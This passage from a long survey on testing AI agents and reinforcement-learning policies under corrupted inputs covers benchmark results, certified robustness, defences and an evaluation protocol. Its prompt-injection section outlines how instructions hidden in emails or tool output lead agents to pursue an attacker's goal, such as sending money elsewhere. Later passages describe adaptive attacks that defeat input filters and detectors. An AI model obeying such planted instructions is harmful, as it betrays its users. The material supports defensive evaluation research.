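The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so the individual scores are somewhat dated.

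Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents without corruption, but with it Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen 36.4. A buyer who compared only the uncorrupted scores would have missed this difference.

In Xu and colleagues' results from five models, the most harmful corruption depended on the kind of work. On APEX-Agents, several corruptions did similar damage, though errors in the written procedure did slightly more than the others. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other corruption. The agent was supposed to ask the user for the missing detail, so this result mostly measures failure to ask and has no close parallel in a camera fault.

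### Does the clean score predict the ranking?

Xu and colleagues conclude that clean scores reveal little about how much a model will lose. They don't calculate how well clean scores predict the corrupted scores themselves, but the table above provides the numbers. On APEX-Agents, the squared differences between each model's clean and corrupted ranks add up to 57.5, so Spearman's rank correlation is

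$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 57.5}{10 \times (10^2 - 1)} = 0.65$$

On Toolathlon, the squared differences add up to only 4, giving 0.98. The robot models in *LIBERO-MOR* fall between the two, at 0.85 for corrupted observations.

Both figures are rough. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9 on APEX-Agents and from about 0.9 to 0.99 on Toolathlon. Those intervals don't account for the small number of tasks. Toolathlon results cover 25 tasks, so each is worth four points, and three models tied at 32%. GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0% can't come from a single pass-or-fail run of 25 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain it. Of 79 Toolathlon tasks, these 25 are the ones for which every run finished within the researchers' computing budget, so they may not be typical.

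One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounts for much of the difference between the benchmarks. It had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but came seventh under corruption. Without it, the correlation on that benchmark rises from 0.65 to 0.88.

Part of the agreement on Toolathlon arises because the corrupted tasks are the same 25 tasks with one input changed. A model that solves only three or four of them with clean inputs is unlikely to solve many more with bad ones, so the weakest models tend to stay at the bottom regardless of how corruption affects performance.

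General ability predicted relative loss much less well. Xu and colleagues compared each model's loss with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. More capable models tended to lose proportionally less, but the rank correlations, recalculated from the published scores, are only about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

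These results are compatible because one concerns how agents rank under corruption and the other concerns how much of their score they lose. If one agent scores 80% and loses three-tenths of that under corruption, while another scores 30% and loses a tenth, they end at 56% and 27%. The clean scores predict the order correctly, even though the better agent is more fragile. On Toolathlon, the best clean score was almost three times the worst, so even large differences in fragility rarely changed the order.

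The predictors also differ, since a clean score on Toolathlon measures skill at those particular tasks, while the index measures general ability. On Toolathlon, models with higher clean scores kept a larger share of them, with a rank correlation of 0.77. APEX-Agents showed no such pattern (−0.13), partly because Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. Its clean score of 40% is surprisingly low for a model that ranks third of the ten on the general index. If something else, such as the 30-minute time limit, caused most of its failures, corrupted inputs would have had little room to lower its score further.

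### The cost of recovering, and failures nobody noticed

A success rate doesn't measure how many tokens an agent uses to succeed. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge for them. Xu and colleagues counted them for Hunyuan-3-High and found that corruption raised the average number used in a successful run by 73% and cut the number of successes per million tokens by 44%. The median hardly changed, since most successful runs used about as many tokens as before, but a few got stuck in loops and used far more.

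Small false edits to a tool's description harmed Hunyuan more than obvious changes to its set of tools. Edits such as a claim that a file reader could open only certain types of file lowered its success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. A false description is easier to overlook than a missing tool because it produces no error message. The samples were tiny, however. The 21.1-point drop amounts to four tasks out of 19, and each of the smaller drops to one task.

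The researchers also read the full records of 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the clean task but failed the corrupted one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It expressed passing doubt in two, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. It never suggested that an instruction, document or tool had been altered. The most common first mistake, made in 13 episodes, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later work.

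In one case, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer trades at 17.1 times its earnings, the purchase price is 4.5 times the target's earnings, and those earnings are $466 million. The correct answer is

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$$

in millions of dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier work, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure. It dismissed the user's instruction to hold the buyer's multiple constant as irrelevant, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. It could have found the missing number by reading more of the deck or asking the user.

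The audit covers only one model's failures, so it can't show how often the model noticed the problem in successful runs. It also lists only ten cases from APEX-Agents, although it is supposed to include every case where the clean run succeeded and the corrupted one failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points on that benchmark over 300 corrupted episodes, equivalent to 123 complete tasks. The rest of the loss would have to come from partial credit, which seems like a lot, unless the published score is wrong. The 0.65 correlation depends heavily on that score, so it deserves little weight until someone checks the score.

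### Noise from users and noise from tools

*AgentPerturb* altered tool descriptions but not the tools' replies during a task. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the replies. Its tool noise includes failed calls, truncated data, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant padding, and its user noise includes vague, contradictory and rambling requests. The study used two benchmarks of multi-step service work, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and a set of search questions that involved no conversation with a user.

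Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate this noise. They repeatedly adjusted its prompt to make the noise as damaging as possible to a strong reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same prompt to test every model. The noise is therefore harsher than ordinary user mistakes and tool faults, but milder than an attack designed for each agent.

Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. The next table averages the published scores for all 25 model configurations, some of which are the same model with step-by-step reasoning on or off.

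| Tasks | Clean (%) | Tool noise (%) | User noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64 | 42 | 56 |
| VitaBench | 41 | 32 | 33 |
| Search | 36 | 29 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference is clear on τ²-bench, where tool noise lowered the noise-free score by about a third and user noise lowered it by a ninth, but on VitaBench the two were almost equally harmful. Their explanation is that an agent can often guess what a confused user meant but not what is in a database. Failed calls were the most harmful tool noise, and contradictory requests were the most harmful user noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise near the start or the end.

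Clean scores predicted the ranking under tool noise well. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.89 on τ²-bench and 0.92 on VitaBench. These correlations use more rows than those from *AgentPerturb*, but the rows range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, and ranking such unequal models is easier than choosing between two good ones. Some rows are also different settings of the same model, so they are not independent evidence.

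The paper also reports that reasoning ability has little to do with robustness, and that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios because they tend to build elaborate explanations around the noise. Reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, but the claim that it usually reduces robustness looks doubtful given the paper's main table. On τ²-bench under tool noise, reasoning configurations kept 69% of their average clean score, while the others kept 62%. Reasoning models also kept more in three of the other four comparisons, with search the exception. Turning on reasoning for Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised its clean τ²-bench score only from 71% to 73%, but raised its score under tool noise from 48% to 57%.

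An agent may also succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined repeated runs with reworded requests and faulty tools. On travel bookings, agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs, but twice in a row on only 75% of tasks. Rewording requests and adding distractions lowered the overall success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. The only other model tested was GPT-4o, and both are now old. Gupta states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the published results don't show a gap that large. The 12.5-point difference on travel bookings ties for the largest in the comparison of single and repeated runs.

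### Error messages and plausible lies

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks, with and without a warning that tools might fail. In some runs a tool returned an error such as "404". In others it returned a normal-looking reply with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each fault either disappeared when the agent called the tool again or was permanent, in which case the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop.

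| Model | Clean (%) | Error, temporary (%) | Error, permanent (%) | False reply, temporary (%) | False reply, permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| *with a warning* | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| *with a warning* | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

Both models failed more than nine times in ten when they received a temporary false reply without a warning. This should be one of the easiest faults to fix, because a second call returns the right answer, but the models had no error message to prompt them to try again. The robots with frozen cameras had a similar problem, and did worse than those whose cameras went black.

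The warning raised Gemini's success with temporary false replies from 6.8% to 43.3%. The false replies were the same with and without the warning, so many of them must have been detectable, and the agent hadn't been checking for them. But Zhu and colleagues seem to have given the warning only in runs with a fault, so the experiment can't show how often a warned agent might waste time rechecking correct replies or reject them.

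Success on ordinary tasks also increased much more with model size than recovery from faults did. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success on ordinary tasks and 5 in recovery. This comparison used only six models, and they came from several developers, so they differed in much more than size.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots face problems closer to those of a robot that relies on a camera. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to 369 desktop tasks. Five change what is on the screen: pop-ups, a different resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows. The others include accidental clicks and lost network connections. Without disturbances, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for this kind of work, solved 24.2% of the tasks, the best clean score of the nine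 existing models tested. Pop-ups cut its score to 10.3%. An older model from the same family fell only from 16.2% to 13.1% with pop-ups, but marks lowered its score almost as much, to 13.4%. Marks and subtitles barely affected UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Most of the models are now outdated, and several solved so few clean tasks that their losses mean little. Pop-ups are also really on the screen, so the screenshots are accurate, and these tests measure how well an agent handles an unfamiliar screen rather than whether it can detect a false one.

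### Data that gives orders

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as an email. It can work even if the attacker falsifies no facts, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the email's contents as the same kind of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built what became a standard test for these attacks. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each security case works as follows:

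1. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill.
2. The attacker has a different goal, such as sending money to another account.
3. One of the tools returns data, such as an email or a file, that contains the attacker's instruction.
4. A program inspects the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved.

The first version combined 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 cases. Using a program to grade the results matters because an injected instruction could also fool a language-model grader.

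*AgentDojo* reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack with no harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. An ordinary success rate would count an agent as successful even if it paid the user's bill and also sent money to the attacker.

In 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, models that completed more tasks without an attack also completed more under attack, although most lost between 10 and 25 percentage points. But attackers tended to succeed more often against the more capable models. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

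For example, suppose a weak agent obeys 60% of injected instructions but can carry out only 30% of those, so the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. If a stronger agent obeys only 30% but can carry out 80% of those, the attacker succeeds 24% of the time. The stronger agent is more dangerous to use even though it is harder to fool. Giving each agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request would help separate obedience from ability, and according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark now includes such a check.

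The best agents in the 2024 study completed less than 66% of tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against them in less than 25% of cases. Adding an injection detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. These figures come from models more than two years old, tested mostly against generic attacks. Current attack success rates could be lower or higher, because newer models may follow planted instructions less often and newer attacks may be more effective.

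By 2026 the tests had become broader. *AgentDojo* had grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. *VPI-Bench* has 306 cases, across five widely used platforms, in which malicious instructions appear in what a computer-using agent sees on the screen. *RedTeamCUA* includes attacks that begin on a website and continue in the computer's operating system, and it describes computer-using agents as still vulnerable to injected content.

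### Training agents with noise

Developers can try to make agents more robust by including bad inputs in their training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, did this with two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. Their method has the agent attempt each training task many times:

1. Some attempts use clean inputs, while others include user noise or tool noise. At most half are noisy.
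2. The method compares clean attempts only with other clean attempts, and noisy ones only with other noisy ones. This prevents it from penalising an attempt just because its inputs were bad.
3. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within five percentage points of the clean rate, training moves on to more noise and harder noise.

The researchers tested the agents on τ²-bench, VitaBench and the noisy versions from *AgentNoiseBench*. The table averages the published results over six task types. "Ordinary training" is GSPO, the reinforcement-learning method that theirs builds on.

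| Model | Training | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 77 |
| | Ordinary | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77 |
| | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 75 |
| | Ordinary | 35.9 | 27.5 | 76 |
| | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 85 |

Ordinary training raised clean and noisy scores by about the same proportion, so the agents still lost about the same share of their score to noise. Training with noise added four or five points on noisy tasks, where the agents kept a clearly larger share of their clean score. It also added one or two points on clean tasks, unlike the adversarial training that had made simulated robots much less capable.

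Mixing clean and noisy attempts in training mattered much more than increasing the difficulty gradually. On food-delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model scored 21.5% after training with the full method. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 13.3%, barely above the 11.8% it scored without any training, and its clean score fell almost as sharply. Keeping the mixture but not increasing the difficulty gradually lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

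The gains on noisy tasks may not extend to other kinds of bad information. The noise in training closely resembled the noise in the test. In both, users were vague, contradictory or rambling, and tools failed or returned incomplete, misleading or padded replies. Some researchers worked on both papers. Neither the training nor the test included hidden instructions from an attacker, so the results are not evidence of better resistance to prompt injection.

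## When is a reported robustness score misleading?

A robustness score can mislead when it comes from a few attacks and readers treat it as the worst case. Stronger attacks have sharply lowered the scores of agents that had looked robust, in one case from about 4,100 to under 300. Proved guarantees avoid this problem, but so far they cover only very small corruptions. The ratio of an agent's score under corrupted observations to its normal score can also mislead, because it can be high for an agent that performs badly anyway or ignores its observations.

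### Upper and lower limits

An agent's score under attack is only an upper limit on its true worst-case score, since an untried attack might do more damage. A *certificate* is a proved lower bound on performance for every corruption within a stated budget. Together they give a range:

$$\text{certified score} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case score} \;\le\; \text{lowest score under any attack tried}$$

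Suppose an agent scores 90 with clean observations, 70 under one attack and 55 under another, and has a certificate guaranteeing a score of at least 20. Its true worst-case score is between 20 and 55. If a paper reported only the attack results, its retention ratio would be 61% (55/90), but the true figure could be as low as 22% (20/90). The range can only narrow as researchers try more attacks, which may lower the upper limit, or find a better proof, which would raise the lower one.

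The range is valid only if the attacks and the certificate apply to the same agent and the same perturbation set. Both limits are also usually estimated from a finite number of episodes, so two close estimates may be in the wrong order by chance.

### Scores that fell when the attacks improved

SA-PPO, the training method that penalises changes in behaviour, looked very robust under some attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2021) retested it with their learned adversary, SA-RL. The table shows their results for random noise and four of the attacks.

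| Robot | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

A tester who used only the critic-based attack would have concluded that Hopper was immune, but Hopper kept just 29% of its clean score under SA-RL. The critic-based attack raised the scores of three robots, a clear sign that it wasn't finding harmful observations. Ant kept 79% of its clean score under the RS attack and 59% under SA-RL. HalfCheetah did much better, keeping 83% under SA-RL.

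A learned adversary can also be too weak, depending on how it was trained. Nakanishi and colleagues trained adversaries with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and used them against PPO agents trained with a similar penalty. Each score is an average over 20 episodes.

| Test | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4,323 | 3,617 |
| Random noise | 4,320 | 3,620 |
| MAD | 4,305 | 3,236 |
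| RS | 4,097 | 3,514 |
| SA-RL, trained with PPO | 4,101 | 1,528 |
| SA-RL, trained with SAC | 293 | 3,686 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 3,967 | 2,188 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 281 | 3,278 |

The Walker2d agent kept at least 92% of its score under every attack in the table except those by SAC-trained adversaries, which cut it to less than 7%. Testing without them would have made the agent look robust. On Hopper, the PPO-trained adversaries did the damage, and one SAC-trained adversary did none. Neither algorithm is reliably better at finding weaknesses, so a tester needs both.

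The Walker2d score of 293 has a standard deviation of 900. These figures could come from one normal episode out of 20 and near-total failure in the other 19.

### How added noise can give a guarantee

Most certificates for agents on larger tasks use *randomised smoothing*, which adds noise to the agent's own observations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this can guarantee the result of a whole episode:

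1. At every step, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation before the policy reads it.
2. Run many episodes without an attacker and count how often the agent succeeds.
3. Use that count to calculate $p$, a cautious estimate of the success rate that allows for sampling error.
4. Reduce $p$ to allow for the attacker:

$$P(\text{success under attack}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

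Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. $B$ is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the L2 norm of all its changes taken together.

The attack shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the noisy observations are nearly as likely with the attack as without it, so the agent's chance of success can't change much. The guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including one that adapts to what the agent has done so far.

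| Success rate with noise, no attack | B/σ = 0.5 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

To certify an average return instead of a success rate, the method applies the same formula to the chance of exceeding each return level and adds up the results.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a version of Pong that ends after one point. In both games, the smoothed agent's certified score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. Under attack, the smoothed agents scored much higher than their certificates guaranteed, and the researchers could not tell whether the certified scores were too low or the attack was too weak. Some combinations of game and policy do as badly as the formula allows, so a better guarantee would need more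 information about the game or the agent.

### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use noise to certify individual actions. Their method averages the agent's value estimates for each action over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice can't change as long as the L2 norm of the attacker's change is below

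$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

For Pong, they found that noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents. With σ = 0.02 and averages of 0.60 and 0.50, the radius is 0.0025. The PA-AD attack that made a Pong agent lose every point could change each input by up to 0.0002 (its L-infinity budget). Across 28,224 inputs, that allows an L2 change of up to 0.034, about 13 times the radius.

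To certify the total reward, the method follows every action that an attacker could cause at each step and finds the lowest return among the resulting episodes. This requires a deterministic game, and the number of possible episodes grows quickly. For some agents, the certificate equaled the score under an actual attack over a wide range of budgets. On Pong, however, the method gave non-zero certificates only for small amounts of noise and small budgets.

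Wu and colleagues also found that agents with the same score under attack could have very different certificates. A table of attack results would not show this difference.

Like the coin-flipper's steadiness, a certificate for single actions is no evidence that the agent is competent.

### Small budgets and the cost of noise

The budgets that researchers can certify are tiny compared with many real faults. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, developed a training method that aims directly at better certificates. In one-round Pong, they report noticeable gains for total budgets up to about 64 brightness levels out of 255. A round lasts around 100 steps. Spread evenly over 100 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, that budget allows a change of

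$$\frac{63.75}{\sqrt{100} \times 84} = 0.076$$

brightness levels per pixel. Turning a single pixel from black to white in one frame would use four times the whole budget. A sticker, a frozen camera or a moved camera is far outside the guarantee.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. If an attacker can make a change of size ε at each of $H$ steps, the total budget is $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. If ε is a tenth of σ and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with noise alone, the certified success rate is 61% for 100 steps and 3% for 1,000. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

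Adding more noise makes the attacker's budget smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the task harder. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time with σ = 1 and 90% with σ = 2. The certified success rates are 91% and 78% against a total budget of 1, but 25% and 41% against a budget of 3, so the lower noise level is better only for the smaller budget. With either noise level, the agent has to act on noisy observations even when nobody is attacking.

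Wang and colleagues say the certified return of such agents is significantly lower than their return without noise and quickly falls to zero as the budget grows. Their training method as much as doubled the certified return on a version of CartPole, with smaller gains on Atari, but it roughly doubled training time in most tasks. Their agents earned higher returns under attack than their certified returns, partly because the attacks used their budget from the first step instead of saving it for critical moments.

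A certificate's assumptions matter as much as its number. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended certificates to operators who care more about bad outcomes than about the average. Its derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had proved that, for their own bound, this case also covers attacks spread over the episode. Because Li and colleagues assume the restriction, it is safer to read their guarantee as covering one false observation at the start.

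Moderately risk-averse training also raised the certificates, especially at large budgets, while too much risk aversion lowered them. In the lunar-landing task, the largest budgets were close to 20 times σ, where smoothing guarantees almost nothing beyond the lowest possible return. Risk-averse training may help there simply because it makes the worst landings less bad.

### A benchmark with some suspicious scores

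*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) ran 115,200 episodes covering 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. It trained agents with three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on two tasks, landing a spacecraft using eight input numbers (LunarLander) and driving in traffic using 25 (Highway). The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. The defences filtered each observation before the agent received it.

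Each combination had 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The score is the area under the return-versus-budget curve, divided by the same area for the unattacked, unfiltered agent. A score of 1 means no change. The next table shows results for FGSM and PGD with no filter and with five of the filters.

| Task and agent | Attack | No filter | Moving average | Added noise | 4-bit rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
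|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | FGSM | 1.282 | 0.825 | 1.293 | 1.510 | −16.6 | −11.7 |
| | PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.827 | 0.387 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
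| Highway, DQN | FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| | PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |
| | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

On LunarLander, the PPO agent seems to benefit from attacks because it performed poorly without them. Its best average return in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as close to a random baseline. Small disturbances sometimes improved its behaviour by chance, and dividing by a low clean return magnified the effect. An agent whose return rises from 20 to 28 under attack has a ratio of 1.4, while one whose return falls from 270 to 215 has a ratio of 0.8 but is still far more useful.

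The PPO agent on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with every filter. The agent may hardly use its observations and choose nearly the same actions whatever they are. The benchmark reuses random seeds, so an agent whose actions didn't change would get exactly the same return. The test might also be unable to detect harm, for example because the agent's mistakes don't affect the reward or because the altered observations never reach it. Feeding the agent observations from unrelated episodes would help distinguish these explanations. If its actions stayed the same, it would be ignoring its inputs. If its actions changed but its return didn't, the task would be a poor test of robustness.

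Highway's SAC agent also looks immune without a filter, but the benchmark allowed smaller changes to its inputs than to DQN's. It used an L-infinity limit for agents that choose from a list of actions and an L2 limit for agents with continuous controls. With 25 inputs, DQN's L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 0.25, five times SAC's limit, so the two agents' scores can't be compared directly.

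### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Some of the filters did much more damage than the attacks. FGSM reduced the LunarLander DQN agent's score to 0.793, and adding the detector reduced it to −2.018. (Returns in LunarLander can be negative.) With the detector in place, the score was almost the same under all three attacks, which suggests that the detector caused the damage. When it flags an observation as suspicious, it substitutes the last one it accepted. If it often flags ordinary movement, the agent is often acting on outdated observations.

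Rounding may have been harmful because it was too coarse. Four bits give 16 levels, which are 0.133 apart for an input that runs from −1 to 1. Rounding can therefore change a reading by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack budget of 0.05. Four-bit rounding might do less harm to images, where the agent can combine many pixels.

The moving average, which replaces each observation with the mean of the last three, lowered the score in nine of the 18 combinations of agent and attack, raised it in six and left it unchanged in three. *RoAd-RL* therefore overstates the case when it claims that this filter performs consistently well. The filter did have the best single result, raising SAC's score under PGD on LunarLander from 0.590 to 0.752. But on Highway it cut SAC's score almost in half, although the attacks alone had not changed it.

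The most useful check would be to run every filter without an attack. Mohan and colleagues included such runs among the 192 combinations, but the published table reports results only for agents under attack.

Averaging over budgets can also hide a collapse at the largest budget. Suppose an agent keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025, and its return then falls linearly to a fraction $x$ of that level at 0.05. Its area score is 0.75 + 0.25$x$, so a score of 0.793 would mean it kept only 17% of its return at the largest budget.

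### When a simple attack beats a stronger one

Without a filter, FGSM did more damage than PGD to four of the six agents and tied with it on a fifth, even though PGD takes ten steps to FGSM's one and should usually do at least as well. PGD was far stronger against the sixth agent, SAC on LunarLander.

Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push an observation across a sensitive boundary. PGD's settings could also explain why it did less harm than FGSM. As in *ARB4WM*, each PGD step was only a tenth of the budget. If seven steps go one way and three go the other, the input moves by only 40% of the budget, whereas FGSM always uses all of it. Both attacks also increase the policy's training loss, which is only a stand-in for lost reward, so reaching a higher loss doesn't always do more harm. Testing PGD with larger steps and several random starting points would show whether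 it was badly configured. Until then, the scores may overstate how robust the agents are.

### Why an attack has to include the defence

In *RoAd-RL*, each attack computes its false observation using the unfiltered agent, and the filter then alters that observation. This tests the defence against an attacker who doesn't know the filter exists. An *adaptive attack* is designed against the agent and defence being tested, so it can exploit the filter's weaknesses as well as the agent's.

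If an attacker alternates between errors of +ε and −ε, the moving average reduces the error in the observation to ε/3, so the filter seems to work well. But an attacker who knows about the filter can use +ε every time, and the full error gets through, just as a constant sensor bias would.

Rounding an agent's inputs can make it look more robust than it is. A small change to an input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show a gradient attack how to change the input. An attacker can get around this by using a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient, or by searching without gradients. An attacker could also defeat a detector by making changes too small to flag, or by deliberately triggering false alarms so that the agent keeps acting on an old observation.

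Keeping the filter secret is poor protection. Kumar and colleagues point out that an adversary can infer how a defence works by watching the agent's earlier actions, and then adapt the attack.

The simplest way to build an adaptive test is to attack the filter and the policy together as a single agent. SA-RL suits this well because it needs no gradients. If the filter stores past readings, the adversary should receive them too, because they can change the effect of a false reading.

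## How can noise and deception be built into an evaluation protocol?

A tester can build noise and deception into an evaluation by running each task with working inputs and again with corrupted ones, keeping everything else the same. The harder parts are choosing realistic corruptions, checking that the corrupted tasks can still be done, and running enough episodes to trust the results. A workable procedure has eight steps:

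1. List everything the agent observes.
2. Describe the conditions of use and the attackers to plan for.
3. Choose corruptions and severities.
4. Check that the corrupted tasks can still be done.
5. Run matched clean and corrupted episodes.
6. Attack the agent with increasing strength, within a stated computing budget.
7. Test it on corruptions that its developers haven't seen.
8. Report the score for each condition, with its uncertainty.

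In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot with an arm fetches items from warehouse shelves for a packing station. A delivery succeeds if the right item arrives within five minutes and the robot hits nothing. With clean observations, 95% of deliveries succeed.

### What the robot observes, and who might interfere

The list of channels should include software inputs as well as sensors:

| Channel | Plausible fault | Plausible interference |
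|---|---|---|
| Overview camera | Dirty lens, frozen image | Misleading picture on a box |
| Wrist camera | Motion blur, black image | Misleading picture on an item |
| Lidar | Missing returns from shiny wrapping | False laser signals |
| Wheel and motion sensors | Constant bias | Little, without opening the robot |
| Shelf labels | Torn or faded label | Swapped or forged label |
| Order messages | Late or repeated message | Forged order |

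Corruption should enter the system where the real fault would. A lidar fault should be added to the raw scan, before any filtering, because the filter is part of the system being tested. If two programs use the same camera, both should receive the same corrupted image.

Maintenance records can show testers how often lenses get dirty or messages arrive late, but for attacks they need a threat model. For this robot, the threat model might assume an attacker who can watch deliveries for a day and replace up to two shelf labels, but can't open the robot or read its software. The company could also run a white-box test, as long as it reports the result separately.

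### Choosing corruptions and severities

Severity is easiest to interpret in physical units, such as seconds for a camera freeze, which could be tested at one, five and thirty. One setting should match faults that are common in normal use, another should match the limit in the sensor's specification, and a third should exceed it. When the fault starts also matters, since a frozen camera may do more harm before the gripper closes than after.

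In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) based their noise on a specification. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation by adding errors to the position it perceived for a nearby vehicle. The errors grew with distance, and for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, their standard deviation along the road was two metres.

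They treated this noise as an upper limit, so a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That argument is incomplete because their model draws a new error at each moment and omits constant biases, which can do more harm.

*Robust Gymnasium*, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, is a useful model for organising such tests. It builds each test from an ordinary task and one or more "disruptors", which are modules that alter one part of the loop between agent and environment:

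- An observation disruptor changes the state or reward that the agent sees.
- An action disruptor changes the agent's action before it takes effect.
- An environment disruptor changes the world itself, for example the wind, gravity or the length of a robot's leg.

With disruptors on observations and actions, one step of the loop is

$$\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot|\tilde s_t), \qquad \tilde a_t = D_a(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot|s_t, \tilde a_t)$$

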